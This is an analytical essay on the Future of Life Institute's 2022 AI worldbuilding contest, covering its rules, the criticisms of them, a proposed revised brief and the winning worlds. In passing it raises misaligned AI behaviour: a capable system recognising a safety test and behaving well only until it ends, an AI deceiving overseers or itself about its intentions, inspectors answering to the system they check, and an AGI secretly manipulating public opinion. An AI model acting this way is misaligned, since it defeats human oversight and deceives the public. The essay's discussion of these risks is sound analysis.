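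The fourth part was an original piece of art, video, music or other non-text media, with video and music limited to five minutes. In its *FLI January 2022 Newsletter* (2022), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) said it had designed the contest to appeal broadly, with artistic as well as conceptual parts. Several commenters on its launch post were less keen, because they felt able to write but not to draw or compose. One suggested that FLI hire an artist to illustrate the finalists' worlds, which would have made it easier to enter alone and given the published worlds a common look.

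### What "plausible" and "aspirational" meant

Every world had to be plausible and aspirational. Aguirre explained that a plausible world makes sense, is internally consistent, obeys the laws of physics and has believable technology for 2045. An aspirational world is one that people would like to live in.

A world can be plausible in this sense and still be unlikely. One in which alignment proves easy, takeoff is slow and every government behaves well can be consistent and break no law of physics. FLI chose the loose standard on purpose, and wrote on its page about the finished contest that this freedom let the worlds be "as hopeful as possible". As a result, judges had no stated ground for marking down an entry that relied on good luck.

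### The seven ground rules

Ground rules are the facts about the future that a contest fixes for every entrant. FLI set seven, and Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova gave the reasons for them in the podcast.

| Ground rule | FLI's reason |
|---|---|
| The year is 2045 | Most people alive now could expect to see it, so it is easier to imagine than the distant future |
| AGI has existed for at least five years | FLI wanted AI to be the main subject |
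| Technology is advancing rapidly and AI is transforming the world sector by sector | People from any field could write about their own |
| The US, the EU and China have kept a steady, if uneasy, balance of power | Geopolitics stays close to today's, so attention stays on AI |
| India, Africa and South America are quickly becoming major players | Other regions advance but are not yet quite as central |
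| There have been no major wars or other global catastrophes | Partly caution about changing too much, partly optimism |
| The world is not dystopian and the future looks bright | The contest was for futures that people might work toward |

On 21 January FLI added a note to its launch post explaining that the rules state that power upsets, wars and catastrophes did not happen so that entrants would concentrate on how the world avoided them. This is sensible, because entrants who must assume peace may propose methods for avoiding war instead of giving opinions on whether it will happen.

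The rules also limited how much the entries could differ on the six coding questions. Every world had to turn out well, which fixed how the story ends. Entrants could choose what keeps AI safe, but they could hardly write a world without safeguards, because AGI is powerful enough to do great harm and the first prompt assumes that it has stayed under control. The rules narrowed the options for AI's capability by excluding AI that still needs supervision, and for the speed of progress by excluding a stall. Entrants could still choose who controls AI and where to set the story.

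That leaves 12 of the 18 answers, and 2 × 2 × 3 × 1 × 3 × 1, or 36, of the 729 combinations. Even thousands of excellent entries could not have gone beyond those 36. This is a minor fault in a contest whose main purpose was hope. But a sponsor who wanted more range would need different rules, and could discover this by doing the same kind of count before spending any money.

### Judging and prizes

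The judges had a month to choose 20 finalists. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) would then publish the finalists' worlds for another month so that anyone could vote and comment on them, and the judges would use this feedback to rank them. Public opinion is good evidence of whether a world is aspirational but much weaker evidence of whether the route to it could work, and a vote on which future people like will tend to favour pleasant futures over difficult ones. For a later contest, *Superintelligence Imagined*, FLI had its judges vote based on three stated criteria.

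At launch, FLI offered $20,000 for first place, $10,000 for each of two second-place entries, $2,000 for each of five third-place entries, and $1,000 for each of ten fourth-place entries, a total of $60,000. The judges could also award up to five discretionary prizes of up to $2,000 each. These would bring the total to at most $70,000, although FLI had advertised a purse of more than $100,000.

The difference probably comes from a bonus for teams. Aguirre said that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) would pay larger teams more, doubling the prize for a team of five. If teams of five won half of the $60,000, the main prizes would cost $90,000, and the discretionary prizes would bring the total to $100,000. If they won everything, the main prizes alone would cost $120,000. FLI's page on the finished contest lists the purse as "up to $100,000", so the actual cost presumably depended on who won.

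The bonus made collaboration more attractive. Each member of a winning team of five would receive two-fifths of what a lone winner got, compared with one-fifth without the bonus. For someone who cared only about the money, joining four others would pay if it made winning more than two and a half times as likely. The contest drew 352 people in 144 teams, an average of about 2.4 per team, so most teams had fewer than five members.

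There were also 18 main prizes for 20 finalists. Almost every finalist could expect some money, and the public feedback mainly affected how much.

### Kokotajlo's objection

The comparison with COVID under FLI's launch post was Kokotajlo's, posted under the name kokotajlod. He had no quarrel with asking for a good future, or for one that would appeal to ordinary people. He objected to the way that writers would reach it. His argument has four steps:

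1. How well the future goes depends partly on facts that people can hardly influence, such as the speed of takeoff.
2. Writers who must describe a good future will choose convenient values for those facts instead of likely ones.
3. The stories as a group will therefore misrepresent the facts, quite apart from ending more happily than the real future probably will.
4. People who use the stories as targets will plan for conditions that do not exist, and their plans will fail.

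Planning from the optimistic COVID stories in his comparison could be worse than useless. Suppose that in the stories each infected person infects 1.5 others. A lockdown that cuts contacts by 40 per cent would reduce this to 0.9, and the outbreak would shrink. If the true figure is 3, the same lockdown would reduce it only to 1.8, and the outbreak would keep growing while people still lived under the restrictions.

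The line between what people can and cannot influence is less clear than the argument requires. Kokotajlo expected the COVID writers to exaggerate obedience to lockdowns, for example, but obedience depends partly on what governments do. The speed of takeoff may also depend on governments. Plan A, from his AI Futures Project, recommends a deal between governments that would stretch AI development over a decade or so. A contest organizer therefore can't simply forbid slow takeoffs. The rules would need to allow a slow takeoff that two governments brought about by agreeing to it and inspecting each other's data centres, but not one that occurs because the technology happened to be slow.

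FLI's rules gave every writer the same convenient assumption, that AGI would exist for at least five years without making the world unrecognizable. One of the people responsible for the rule defended it by citing Metaculus, a forecasting website, which then gave about a 20 per cent chance that takeoff would last more than 60 months. A takeoff that slow is far from impossible, but on that figure the rules probably put every entrant in a kinder world than the one to expect.

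Jackson Wagner, a scriptwriter with an interest in new institutions, defended the contest in the comments on its launch post before he entered. In *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, he wrote that he had no connection with FLI and that the finalist World-88 was his own. He later returned to the launch post to say he was surprised by how gloomy many of the stories were about powerful companies and the climate. They were mostly not gloomy about alignment, however, and he thought many entrants did not realize that it was a hard problem.

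If Wagner is right, the result is much as Kokotajlo predicted, but partly for a different reason. Kokotajlo imagined writers who know the likely facts and adjust them to get a happy ending. Writers who have never heard that alignment is hard will simply assume it is easy. Telling them not to cheat would not help much, because they would not know they were cheating, so the organizer has to tell them the facts.

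Wagner also admitted to playing on "easy mode". The world in his story makes better decisions by using new institutions such as prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, and he had made their spread look effortless. He wrote that in reality it would be a long shot requiring a lot of hard work, some of which he hoped the story would inspire. A contest can give every entrant realistic background facts and still receive stories in which politics is too easy, a weakness unrelated to takeoff or alignment.

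The prediction that plans will fail is most convincing for plans that depend on getting an amount right, such as how strict a safety test should be or how long a pause should last, and less convincing for inventions. For example, an AI assistant with a legal duty to its user might be useful whether takeoff lasts one year or ten, even though its inventors imagined a fairly benign future. FLI could reasonably take ideas for institutions from its winners while distrusting their timetables.

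Planning around favourable facts can also make sense. Forethought's *Is flourishing predetermined* advises people working on one of several factors that multiply together to act as if they were optimistic about the others. For example, if alignment proves impossible, better government may be worth nothing, so people working on government should concentrate on cases where alignment succeeds.

Whether this defends a hopeful story depends on how much anyone could achieve if alignment is hard. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that alignment is easy. A plan made for that case works 80 per cent of the time if alignment is easy and never if it is hard, giving it a 24 per cent chance overall. A more cautious plan works half the time if alignment is easy. It beats the first plan if it has more than about a 13 per cent chance of working when alignment is hard. If no plan has that much chance,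 the writer of the hopeful story is right to plan for the easy case, but she needs to recognise and state that her plan depends on a 30 per cent chance.

### The proposed remedy

Kokotajlo proposed that entrants keep the background facts realistic and reach the good outcome only through people's actions. Those actions could be very hard, since people can still aim at a difficult goal. He added that FLI could judge entries on that realism and harshly mark down any that lacked it. He thought it was even more important to warn the people who would later draw lessons from the stories.

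A commenter affiliated with FLI agreed that the interesting futures are the ones that go well "due to agency rather than luck", and said the organizers would consider adjusting the rules. FLI's page about the finished contest still lists the original seven ground rules.

The remedy leaves open whose idea of realistic facts the organizer should use. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organization, published the range of its judges' opinions when it held a contest on AI worldviews. Their estimates ran from about 10 to about 45 per cent for the chance of AGI by 2043, and from about 5 to about 50 per cent for the chance of an existential catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. A panel that disagrees tenfold about the danger can't honestly give entrants a single set of facts, and if it did, every entry would share any mistake the panel made.

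An organizer could instead write several sets of rules and assign them at random. Four sets would cover every combination of fast or slow takeoff with hard or manageable alignment, so slow takeoff would not always come with easy alignment. With 144 teams, each set would go to 36. An organizer who mainly wanted policy ideas could instead assign the sets in proportion to their likelihood. Based on the 2022 Metaculus figure, about 29 of the 144 teams would then write about a takeoff longer than five years. Either way, entrants could no longer choose the easy world, and readers could compare how different authors handled the same difficult conditions.

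### Whether AGI could leave the world so familiar

Other critics thought that no realistic story could satisfy the ground rules. One expected superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, within a couple of years of AGI. A singularity would follow at once, with technological change so fast that it transforms the world beyond recognition. On that view, the US, the EU and China could not still be in an uneasy balance five years after AGI. A commenter, Czynski, went further and said the rules excluded even a slow takeoff. He argued that if AI can improve itself to any real extent, it will transform the whole economy at once, not "sector by sector", and upset world politics in the process.

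A commenter called Rohin replied that the rules left the meaning of AGI open enough for an author to apply the term to the AI that exists seven years before a singularity and set the story two years before it. He gave an example based on a well-known definition of slow takeoff, under which the world economy doubles over eight years before it ever doubles over two. Doubling in eight years means growth of about 9 per cent a year. If growth reaches that rate halfway through the eight years, and the AI of that moment counts as AGI, then four years pass before the two-year doubling starts and two more before it ends, so a singularity comes more than six years after AGI.

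Rohin's example shows that five years of AGI can come before a singularity, but not that the great powers would stay in balance during those years. Czynski answered that growth at that pace would itself disrupt politics, and nothing in the example rebuts this. The example also depends on authors being free to decide what counts as AGI, and Yelizarova limited that freedom in the podcast by defining AGI as AI at least as good as a human at every task.

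The commenter who took partial responsibility for the rules said that FLI wanted a scenario that was "interesting (AGI) but not too interesting". FLI had kept the rest of the world familiar to vary one thing at a time, the commenter said, and later contests could use more radical assumptions. FLI did not claim that the combination of conditions in its rules was the most likely one. In the podcast, Aguirre admitted the tension between powerful AI and a largely familiar world, and said that resolving it was part of the entrants' job.

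Some critics then found ways to meet the rules. Kokotajlo described a world in which an AGI holds all the real power but does what people want. People still want the US, the EU and China to matter, so the AGI leaves many decisions to them, and it releases new technology slowly to avoid shocking anyone. He asked if this reading would be acceptable. Wagner, who could not speak for FLI, thought this was exactly the kind of work the contest was meant to encourage. One would-be entrant, who also expected AGI to arrive abruptly and be hard to control, said the five-year rule had been easy to satisfy.

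These solutions show that the rules allowed more variety than they seemed to, and that an entry could obey them while defeating their purpose. Wagner pointed out that life could get steadily better until 2045 in a world where nobody had solved alignment and AI was going to destroy humanity by 2050. He expected the judges to dislike such an entry, but it breaks none of the seven rules unless the judges decide that a doomed future isn't bright. He also suggested a world whose inventor tells an AGI to limit growth to 15 per cent a year and prevent wars by manipulating public opinion a little. He thought this would satisfy the rules perfectly, but many readers would call a world where one person secretly manipulates public opinion a dystopia.

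### The charge of propaganda

Czynski's other objection was moral. *Eutopia is Scary*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky which he cited, argues that any truly good future would frighten people today, just as the present would alarm visitors from the past. FLI's rules required a future that was both good and familiar. Czynski concluded that all the entries would be false, and that FLI would be lying if it used them in its messages. He thought the harm would be worse if FLI came to believe the entries and based its priorities on them.

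He applied this to all four of FLI's aims. He argued that positive thinking does harm if it misleads, and that invented events are not evidence about which projects deserve support. FLI would select the wrong collaborators if it began its search with a false picture, and basing its messaging on reassuring futures would mean promising the public something that could not happen.

Wagner answered that the contest was about 2045, not the final state of civilization. People who controlled an AGI might well ask it to introduce changes slowly, so 2045 could be familiar even if 2145 was not. He then argued that a good future must have some honest description that shows why it is good. Otherwise its supporters could only keep their plans secret, invent a nicer story, or tell the truth and frighten people into demanding something else. Czynski objected that an appealing, honest description need not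 exist just because it would be convenient, and he thought a version of keeping the plans secret was about right.

That last step would trouble most readers more than anything in FLI's rules. People can't consent to living in a good future that nobody can describe to them. Wagner's position seems to me a better basis for public debate, but it needs more support, since he mainly showed that the alternatives were unpleasant.

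Kokotajlo supported a narrower version of the charge. He said he would be enthusiastic about the contest without its unrealistic constraints, but that with them it looked like propaganda. Wagner replied that an unlikely story can be an honest description of a goal. Wagner thought AGI would more likely than not end in disaster, but he saw nothing wrong with writing about the smaller chance that it would not. He compared such a story to a rocket company's plan to colonize Mars, which also begins as an improbable story and is useful if it sets out the steps. He accepted that a story with a 0.001 per cent chance of happening might mislead people by making its outcome look more likely than it is. He also agreed with Kokotajlo that the contest would tempt writers to say alignment had turned out to be easy.

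Wagner thought the greatest risk of dishonesty came from what FLI would be willing to publish. If the most realistic way to reach a good 2045 was for a small group to secretly control AI, but FLI would only publish stories in which governments cooperate, entrants would write the more acceptable story even if they believed in it less.

The charge of propaganda therefore depends mostly on how a sponsor uses the stories. FLI told entrants plainly that worldbuilding was not prediction, and Yelizarova said that FLI was not pushing any particular future. Entrants who read the rules were not deceived. But FLI also hoped that storytellers would use the worlds, and people who see only a cheerful film based on a winning world will not have read the rules, so the film itself needs to tell them that it is not a prediction.

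### A revised brief

The brief below changes the parts of FLI's rules that drew the objections. It keeps the timeline, most of the prompts and the happy ending, since even Kokotajlo accepted that the futures should be good. An organizer could fill in the dates and prizes and copy the left-hand column into a call for entries.

| Instruction to entrants or judges | Objection it answers |
|---|---|
| Your world must be one that many people would be glad to live in. It is a goal, not a forecast. State on the first page, as a percentage, how likely you think it is. We will print your figure wherever we publish the story. | Hopeful stories mislead the public about what is likely |
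| We will send you a sheet of background facts, drawn by lot from four. It fixes how fast AI would advance if nobody intervened, how hard alignment is and what warnings people get. You may not change these facts, but people in your story may respond to them. | Writers choose convenient facts, or do not know the likely ones |
| AGI means AI that can do every task at least as well as a person. It arrives in the year on your sheet, and your story ends five years later. | Authors can satisfy the rules by redefining AGI |
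| Start with today's balance of power. You may change it, but explain how. | AGI would upset world politics |
| Mark the five decisions that matter most to your good outcome. For each, say who makes it, who opposes it and what it costs them. Difficult decisions are welcome. | Reforms spread without effort |
| In 300 words, say what happens to your plan if alignment is harder than your sheet says, or takeoff twice as fast. | Plans fail when the facts differ from the story |
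| Describe the ten years after your story ends, and anything important that the public in your world does not know. | A world can look good while heading for disaster or hiding who rules it |
| Include one feature of your world that would disturb a reader today, and explain why its inhabitants accept it. We will not reject an entry because its politics are unpopular. | Good futures would be strange, and sponsors may publish only acceptable ones |
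| Art, music and video are optional. We will pay an artist to illustrate the finalists' worlds. | The media piece deters people who can only write |
| Judges will first score whether the decisions could produce the outcome from the facts on the sheet. The public will then vote on which of the surviving worlds they would like to live in. | A popular vote rewards pleasant worlds over workable ones |

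*Write the story of humanity’s future*, the Protopian Prize's call for fiction, includes a request similar to the instruction about decisions. It asks for people "meeting obstacles" and for plausible progress. Obstacles improve both stories and plans, so an organizer should lose little by making this change.

The background sheets would create a bigger problem, because an entrant who draws a fast takeoff and hard alignment has a much harder job than one who draws the opposite, and may give up. The organizer can reduce the unfairness by awarding separate prizes for each sheet. If FLI had split its $60,000 equally, each of the four groups would have competed for $15,000. If one sheet still attracted no convincing entries, the organizer should publish that result too, because it would suggest where people most lack ideas.

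## What the 2022 contest produced

The Future of Life Institute's Worldbuilding Competition drew about 500 registrations, but only 144 teams finished an entry, according to The Millennium Project (2022). That foresight organization's own team won one of the fourth prizes. The long list of required parts may have discouraged many of the other registrants from finishing. The institute counted 352 members on the 144 teams, which came from 44 countries.

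Judges picked 20 finalists, and eight of those won the larger prizes, from first to third place. The Future of Life Institute had planned two second prizes, but its podcast series *Imagine A World* (2023), for which it interviewed people from all eight teams, lists three second-place worlds. An IEEE Spectrum article, *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022), put the total prize money at up to $140,000. That is twice the announced $70,000, so the figure probably assumes that every winner would earn the full team bonus.

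### Who won

The eight winning entries had 28 members in total, an average of 3.5, compared with about 2.4 across all entries. Mako Yass, the first-place winner, was the only one of the eight to enter alone. Teams had an obvious advantage in a contest that required a timeline, policy answers, fiction and art, though eight winners are too few to prove that this affected the results.

The official count of contributors leaves out at least one person. Jackson Wagner's wife worked on the picture for his team's entry, but he submitted only three names. He explained in an episode of the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* that the couple would otherwise have collected two shares of the prize.

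FLI had hoped to find collaborators outside its usual network, and about half of the winning teams came from outside it. One team consisted of a startup adviser, an aid worker and the co-founder of a science education platform, all in Kenya. Another included a comic artist and Micah White, who co-created the Occupy Wall Street protests. The other half were closer to FLI's usual network. Seven winners came from two Cambridge research centres that study AI and existential risk, and Michael Vassar, who led a third-place team, had been president of the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. Twelve of the 28 winners worked or studied at British universities, although the contest drew entrants from 44 countries.

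### Six of the winning worlds

At the end of *To Light*, Yass's winning entry, people can upload their minds as well as take the pill that wipes out most diseases. Every person holds an almost equal share of the world's resources, and some people build huge structures around the sun. Yass relies on worldwide cooperation to reach this future safely. AI developers agree to a common inspection, with tests that reveal what a system intends and expects before anyone releases it. But a system capable enough to be dangerous may also recognize a test and behave well until it is over. Yass seems to have wanted readers to look for such problems. In a comment under Wagner's guide to the finalists, he pointed them to an appendix where he examines his own proposals more harshly.

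In the Kenyan team's *Digital Nations*, more than 1,000 AGIs exist by 2045, all of which copy the structure of the human brain and run on a new kind of computer. People raise these "digital persons" in nurseries, as they would children, and the team expected this upbringing to give them a human-like capacity for moral knowledge. Nobody owns them, and some establish nations without territory, which people anywhere can join for the health and social benefits. The team offers upbringing as the main safeguard, which seems weak because people with loving parents also commit crimes, and digital persons, unlike humans, can copy themselves.

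*Crossing Points*, by a team mostly from the University of Bristol, is about people whom technology designers tend to forget, including urban families in Indonesia and anti-technology extremists in America. Its AGIs are large and expensive. People consult them in special settings, much as ancient people consulted oracles, and strict regulation keeps them out of daily life. Countries still want to fight, but they do so in a high-stakes virtual arena, which would prevent real wars only if the losers accepted the result.

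In *AI for the People*, by White's team, randomly selected citizens sit on lawmaking committees, and individuals can earn an income by selling their personal data. AI then lets people talk to other animals, and people have to reconsider their place among them. *Computing Counsel*, by a machine-learning expert and two friends from other fields, describes a more commercial world. Advertisers and ad-blocking software fight until the internet as we know it ends, and companies undermine their rivals to hand the rivals' wealth to their own customers. People get better advice from AI systems, which eventually become beings they can have real relationships with. FLI's descriptions of these two worlds leave out how AI stays safe and how countries avoid war. Both teams had to answer prompts on those questions, but FLI evidently found other parts of their worlds more interesting.

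Vassar's *Hall of Mirrors* has a single AGI, Siren, which DeepMind keeps under quarantine. The company screens even the people who listen to Siren's music, and monitors them afterwards. Everyone else lives with narrower AI that is good enough for most office work, so few people notice what they are missing, almost nobody else funds AGI research, and the world avoids an AGI race. In most other ways, this world is unattractive. People live in separate media bubbles and cannot agree on what is real, and in America only a few companies, such as Walmart and Microsoft, can still organize anything large. Some reforms are appealing, though. Employers are not allowed to consider where applicants went to school, and a drug-assisted therapy that prisons first used to settle disputes spreads to the general public.

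### *Core Central*

The Cambridge team built its world, *Meraki*, around one AI system. *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), a summary by the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, places the largest supercomputer ever built under a part of Antarctica that no country claims. The computer hosts Core Central, which directs smaller "cores" for continents, regions and subjects such as health and education. The smaller cores make many decisions themselves, because messages from Antarctica are too slow for machines that think so fast. One of the authors took the idea from the octopus, which has a large part of its brain in its arms.

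Most people rarely notice the cores, which are too alien to talk to. They deal with avatars, cheerful AI systems that often have bodies and work as teachers, doctors, therapists and diplomats.

Countries join the system voluntarily, at least in name. Governments that adopt it can raise living standards, and their neighbours then have to explain to voters why they have not done the same. By 2043 every government uses it. The system looks for policies that are fair to all its members, so countries end up cooperating almost without meaning to. This is the entry's main explanation of how the world avoided war. The timeline ends in 2045, with countries about to vote on forming a single world government. Because the vote has not yet taken place, the entry satisfies FLI's rule that the US, the EU and China keep their balance of power.

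The authors wanted only one such system because two powerful AGIs might have slightly different values, and even if both wanted to help humanity, people could get caught in a struggle between them over how to do it. But if a single system goes wrong, nothing of comparable ability exists to stop it. In the Future of Life Institute's interview with two of the authors, John Burden and Henry Shevlin, the team acknowledged that centralization could lead to totalitarianism. They hoped that people and the AI would keep each other in check.

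The world's safety depends partly on a huge increase in funding for alignment research from the late 2020s, following several scares over runaway AI. It also depends on a technique called intent analysis, which works out what an AI system plans to do before it acts. In the interview's example, an AI whose job is to protect music copyright might decide to erase unlicensed songs from people's memories. Its goal would sound harmless, but anyone who saw the plan would stop it.

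The third safeguard is the Preservation and Alignment Organization, a UN agency with thousands of staff who check that the cores stay aligned and take account of many cultures' values. If a core goes wrong, Core Central removes it.

Each safeguard has a gap. The authors admitted that nobody knows how to do intent analysis and that an AI might deceive even itself about its intentions. They also said the agency could keep an aligned system on course but could not align it in the first place. The interview does not cover a further problem, which is that an AI created the agency and some of its inspectors are avatars that take instructions from the cores. Part of the inspectorate therefore answers to the system it inspects, so the human inspectors would have to be the real check.

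One of the two interviewees also said he was still unsure how he felt about the gap in power between countries that join and those that hold out. The system's use of personal data has a similar flaw. People may opt out, but those who opt in get more benefits, so people who refuse could end up much worse off.

Lara Mani, who studies risk communication and had brought the team together, said that some members had hardly ever tried to think optimistically about these futures. They held back for much of the process, then began to enjoy it. FLI wanted to encourage more positive thinking, and it seems to have succeeded here, if only with the people who wrote the entry.

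### *Peace Through Prophecy*

After writing several long comments defending the contest, Wagner decided he might as well have spent the time on an entry. Holly Oatley, a friend with a background in history, wrote the stories, and Diana Gurvich made the picture.

Wagner (2022), in *[Fiction] Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045*, started from the example of COVID. Most governments handled it badly, even though they had decades of warning about a pandemic and the threat was easy to understand. He concluded that they were unlikely to do better with AI. Many people who work on AI safety hope to get around governments by building a safe superintelligence first and using it to stop anyone from building a dangerous one. Wagner thought that somebody should also try to make governments more competent, and his fictional world shows how this might happen.

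In this scenario, China encourages its local governments in 2024 to automate administration with AI. Most provinces make modest changes, but some let AI models adjust tax rates or use prediction markets to evaluate policies. Their economies grow faster, so other provinces copy them, and then other countries do. Each reform helps governments make better decisions about the next one. Rivalry between countries improves government in this scenario, though in most stories it makes AI more dangerous.

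The US goes furthest with prediction markets, whose prices serve as forecasts. Suppose a share pays $1 if a candidate wins an election, and costs 40 cents. Someone who believes the candidate has a 60 per cent chance expects to gain 20 cents on each share, so she buys, and her buying pushes the price up. In Wagner's America, Congress debates which measures, such as life expectancy, social trust and GDP, to include in an index of how well the country is doing. Traders then bet on whether a proposed law would raise or lower the index. A law with a positive forecast passes automatically if it is easy to understand and respects people's rights. Advocates call this system futarchy.

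The podcast's host, Guillaume Riesen, suggested that voters trading in a market should know a lot about an election's result because they decide it, but a market on economic policy may only reveal what people believe on average, and they could all be wrong. Wagner answered that traders who have studied a question, or feel very sure, will bet more and so have more influence on the price. This helps only if the confident traders are usually right. With elections, that becomes clear within months, when traders who bet wrong lose their money. A law that affects life expectancy might take 20 years to show results, and bad forecasters could keep trading all that time. One commenter on Wagner's post cited an earlier critique of futarchy, which concluded that effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good, should not spend money promoting it.

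Better government does not at first make AI any safer in this world. During the 2030s, governments take over the leading labs and armies rush to use AI, with little thought for alignment. Then, in 2038, American and Chinese military systems in the South China Sea misread each other's movements. Each recommends a more aggressive posture, which alarms the other, and for about a day both countries believe they are under invasion. High-level talks end the crisis, which people call the Flash Crash War. In 2040, governments sign the Delhi Accords. The main terms are:

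- the top labs merge into a single international Alignment Project;
- governments control chip factories and supercomputers and ban dangerous research outside the project;
- they secure likely targets, such as nuclear command systems and the technology for making viruses;
- companies and the public can still use less powerful AI through controlled online access;
- countries accept limits on inequality and on the speed of economic growth.

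The last term, which bars any country from growing much faster than the others, is the most unusual. It gives each country less reason to fear falling behind, and so less reason to cheat. Wagner also thought that nobody would know who stood to gain most from superintelligence, which might make a fair deal easier to reach. That seems optimistic, since a country with the best labs could make a reasonable guess.

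In Wagner's scenario for 2045, the public has access to AI with nearly human ability, and AIs slightly above human level work on medicine and safety research under strict limits. The most advanced designs stay inside secure labs. Humanity has not solved alignment, and Wagner wrote that even this capable, cooperative civilization might still be more likely to fail than succeed when it builds a superintelligence.

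### The eight worlds side by side

The table classifies the worlds based on the interviews, FLI's descriptions and Wagner's published excerpts. A dash marks a question these sources leave open, and "at least human" means only that the contest rules required AGI.

| World | Capability | Speed | Control | Safety | Setting | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *To Light* | Far beyond people | – | Developers, under common inspection | Tests before release | Worldwide, then space | Well |
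| *Core Central* | Far beyond people | Steady | Governments, and increasingly the AI | Intent analysis; UN agency | Worldwide | Well |
| *Peace Through Prophecy* | About as able as people | Steady | Governments | Merged labs; limits on access | Mainly US and China | Well |
| *Crossing Points* | At least human | – | – | Regulated access | Worldwide | Well |
| *Digital Nations* | About as able as people | Steady | The AGIs themselves | Upbringing | Mainly elsewhere | Well |
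| *AI for the People* | At least human | – | – | – | – | Well |
| *Hall of Mirrors* | One AGI far beyond people | Steady | Companies | Quarantine | Mainly US and China | Well, arguably mixed |
| *Computing Counsel* | At least human | – | Companies | – | – | Well |

FLI's rules account for some of the sameness, including the happy endings, so we can't infer from those endings what the entrants would have written otherwise. Even so, the eight worlds cover at least nine of the 12 answers that the rules left open. They include a world set mainly outside the US and China, and several in which AI reaches human ability at a steady pace. The Centre for Future Generations' 2025 set had neither.

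Entrants were free to imagine AI that speeds up its own development, but none of the descriptions or interviews features it. They probably avoided it because explosive progress is hard to fit into a world that must still look familiar after five years of AGI.

Other similarities are less a result of the rules. Entrants could choose how many leading AI systems their worlds had, yet three of the winners put the most dangerous AI in one place: Antarctica, the Alignment Project's labs or DeepMind's quarantine. Rebecca Rapple, a finalist from Portland, Oregon, also imagined a single AGI, connected to nearly every human brain. A single system is easier to guard and to write about. The clear exception is the Kenyan team's entry, which has a thousand digital persons.

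*Core Central* and *Peace Through Prophecy* also depend on the same luck, a frightening but survivable incident that leads governments to take alignment seriously in time. In a comment on FLI's launch post, Kokotajlo had listed such warnings among the things nobody gets to choose.

A less obvious piece of luck in the Cambridge and Kenyan teams' worlds is that people base AGI on the human brain instead of extending today's machine learning. This makes AI easier to trust, because researchers in the Cambridge world can read an AI's intentions and digital persons in the Kenyan world can learn morals from a good upbringing. If AGI comes from larger versions of today's systems instead, both safety stories would need a new argument.

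Four of the worlds also treat AI systems as beings with lives of their own, whether as citizens, companions or fellow inhabitants of the planet, though the rules did not require it. The Cambridge authors, by contrast, admitted that they had not designed their system to value its own survival, so Core Central might destroy part of itself without hesitation.

### The entrants' doubts

Wagner remarked that many entrants were gloomy about companies and the climate but not about alignment, which is only partly true of the winners. Companies behave badly in *Computing Counsel*, and the countries in *Digital Nations* struggle with rising seas and heat. But at least four of the eight winners, including the overall winner, treat alignment as a serious problem. The judges may have preferred such entries, in which case entrants as a whole were less concerned about alignment than the winners were.

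Rapple's world is an example of what Wagner had in mind. Its AGI, TAI, is not directly under human control. TAI has declared that "she loves every soul", and people trust her and think she is helping them live better lives. A capable misaligned AI would make the same declaration. The entry is imaginative in other ways, with a currency that people earn through good deeds and that loses value if they hoard it, but Rapple seems to take the hardest part, aligning the AI, for granted.

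Vassar had a different complaint, about his own story. In the Future of Life Institute's episode on *Hall of Mirrors*, he called it "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive even as soon as it does there and for people to handle it carefully enough to have more than a fraction of a percent chance of survival. His best guess was still that humanity would survive, because he expected AGI to take much longer. FLI's rules required both a good ending and AGI by 2040, which excluded the future he expected.

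Vassar's account of writing the story helps explain how a careful author can end up there. He tried to avoid any assumption with less than about a 10 per cent chance of being true. That is a sensible test for one assumption, but a story needs several, and three independent assumptions at 10 per cent each have only a 0.1 per cent chance of all being true.

He also thought that, AGI aside, the political and economic system he described was more than 70 per cent likely, and perhaps more than 80 per cent, to fall apart before reaching the state in the story.

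Vassar's team left out of its entry a plotline involving open fraud in the 2032 American presidential election. Vassar considered it realistic, but his co-author Matija Franklin seems to have thought it too political. Wagner had warned that entrants would write what FLI was willing to publish. The omission is the kind of self-censorship he meant, though it is only one case and may have been a matter of taste.

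Wagner cautioned in his post that humanity gets lucky in his story and probably won't in reality, and that nobody should use the contest's entries as evidence that alignment will work itself out. In its podcast descriptions, FLI instead warns that it does not endorse the ideas. A listener could easily conclude that a world may be undesirable, when its author mainly thinks it is unlikely.

### What was new and what was missing

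Most of the institutions in the winning worlds had already been described in print. The podcast's episode notes link to encyclopedia articles on prediction markets, liquid democracy (in which voters can pass their votes to someone they trust) and the random selection of lawmakers. Próspera in Honduras, a real city with some power to make its own rules, appears in Wagner's world under its own name. FLI emphasized that Tuvalu, a Pacific island state, announced plans to go virtual within months of *Digital Nations* describing the same thing. But Tuvalu was responding to rising seas, and the timing suggests the idea was already circulating.

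The entries' best contributions are the routes by which old ideas might spread, and a few specific rules. Advocates of better government often struggle to say why any government would reform itself. Wagner's answer is that local officials automate their paperwork and their neighbours envy the results. His limits on growth address a real obstacle to a treaty, the fear of losing ground to a rival. Vassar's ban on employers considering where applicants studied and Wagner's use of markets to evaluate local policies are small ideas that a city could test next year. Neither depends on when AGI arrives or how hard alignment is.

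Wagner's treaty depends on timing. He acknowledged that better government could help a great deal if AGI came in 2070 but not if it came in 2030. The Delhi Accords would arrive about ten years late by the median forecasts that two *AI 2027* authors held at its publication. Using his idea now would require a version that works before governments have improved much.

*Hall of Mirrors* comes closest to the Tool AI future that Foresight commissioned three years later. Narrow systems do most of the useful work, and people keep the only AGI isolated. But Vassar's narrow AI also traps hundreds of millions of people in pornographic fantasy worlds, so the story does little to recommend Tool AI. FLI's rules ruled out the more obvious version, in which people use narrow AI well and choose not to build AGI.

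None of the winners seems to have attempted the case that worries many AI researchers most, in which AI rapidly improves itself, alignment is hard and no accident warns people of the danger. They also don't explain how researchers finally solve alignment, which is understandable, since nobody knows and a made-up solution would have been worse than none. In *Peace Through Prophecy* and *Hall of Mirrors*, alignment is still unsolved in 2045, and people are only keeping the most dangerous systems contained. Wagner had predicted that the judges would dislike a pleasant 2045 followed by disaster a few years later, but they gave second prize to his own world, in which disaster remains quite possible.

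## Film prizes, courses and machine-written novels

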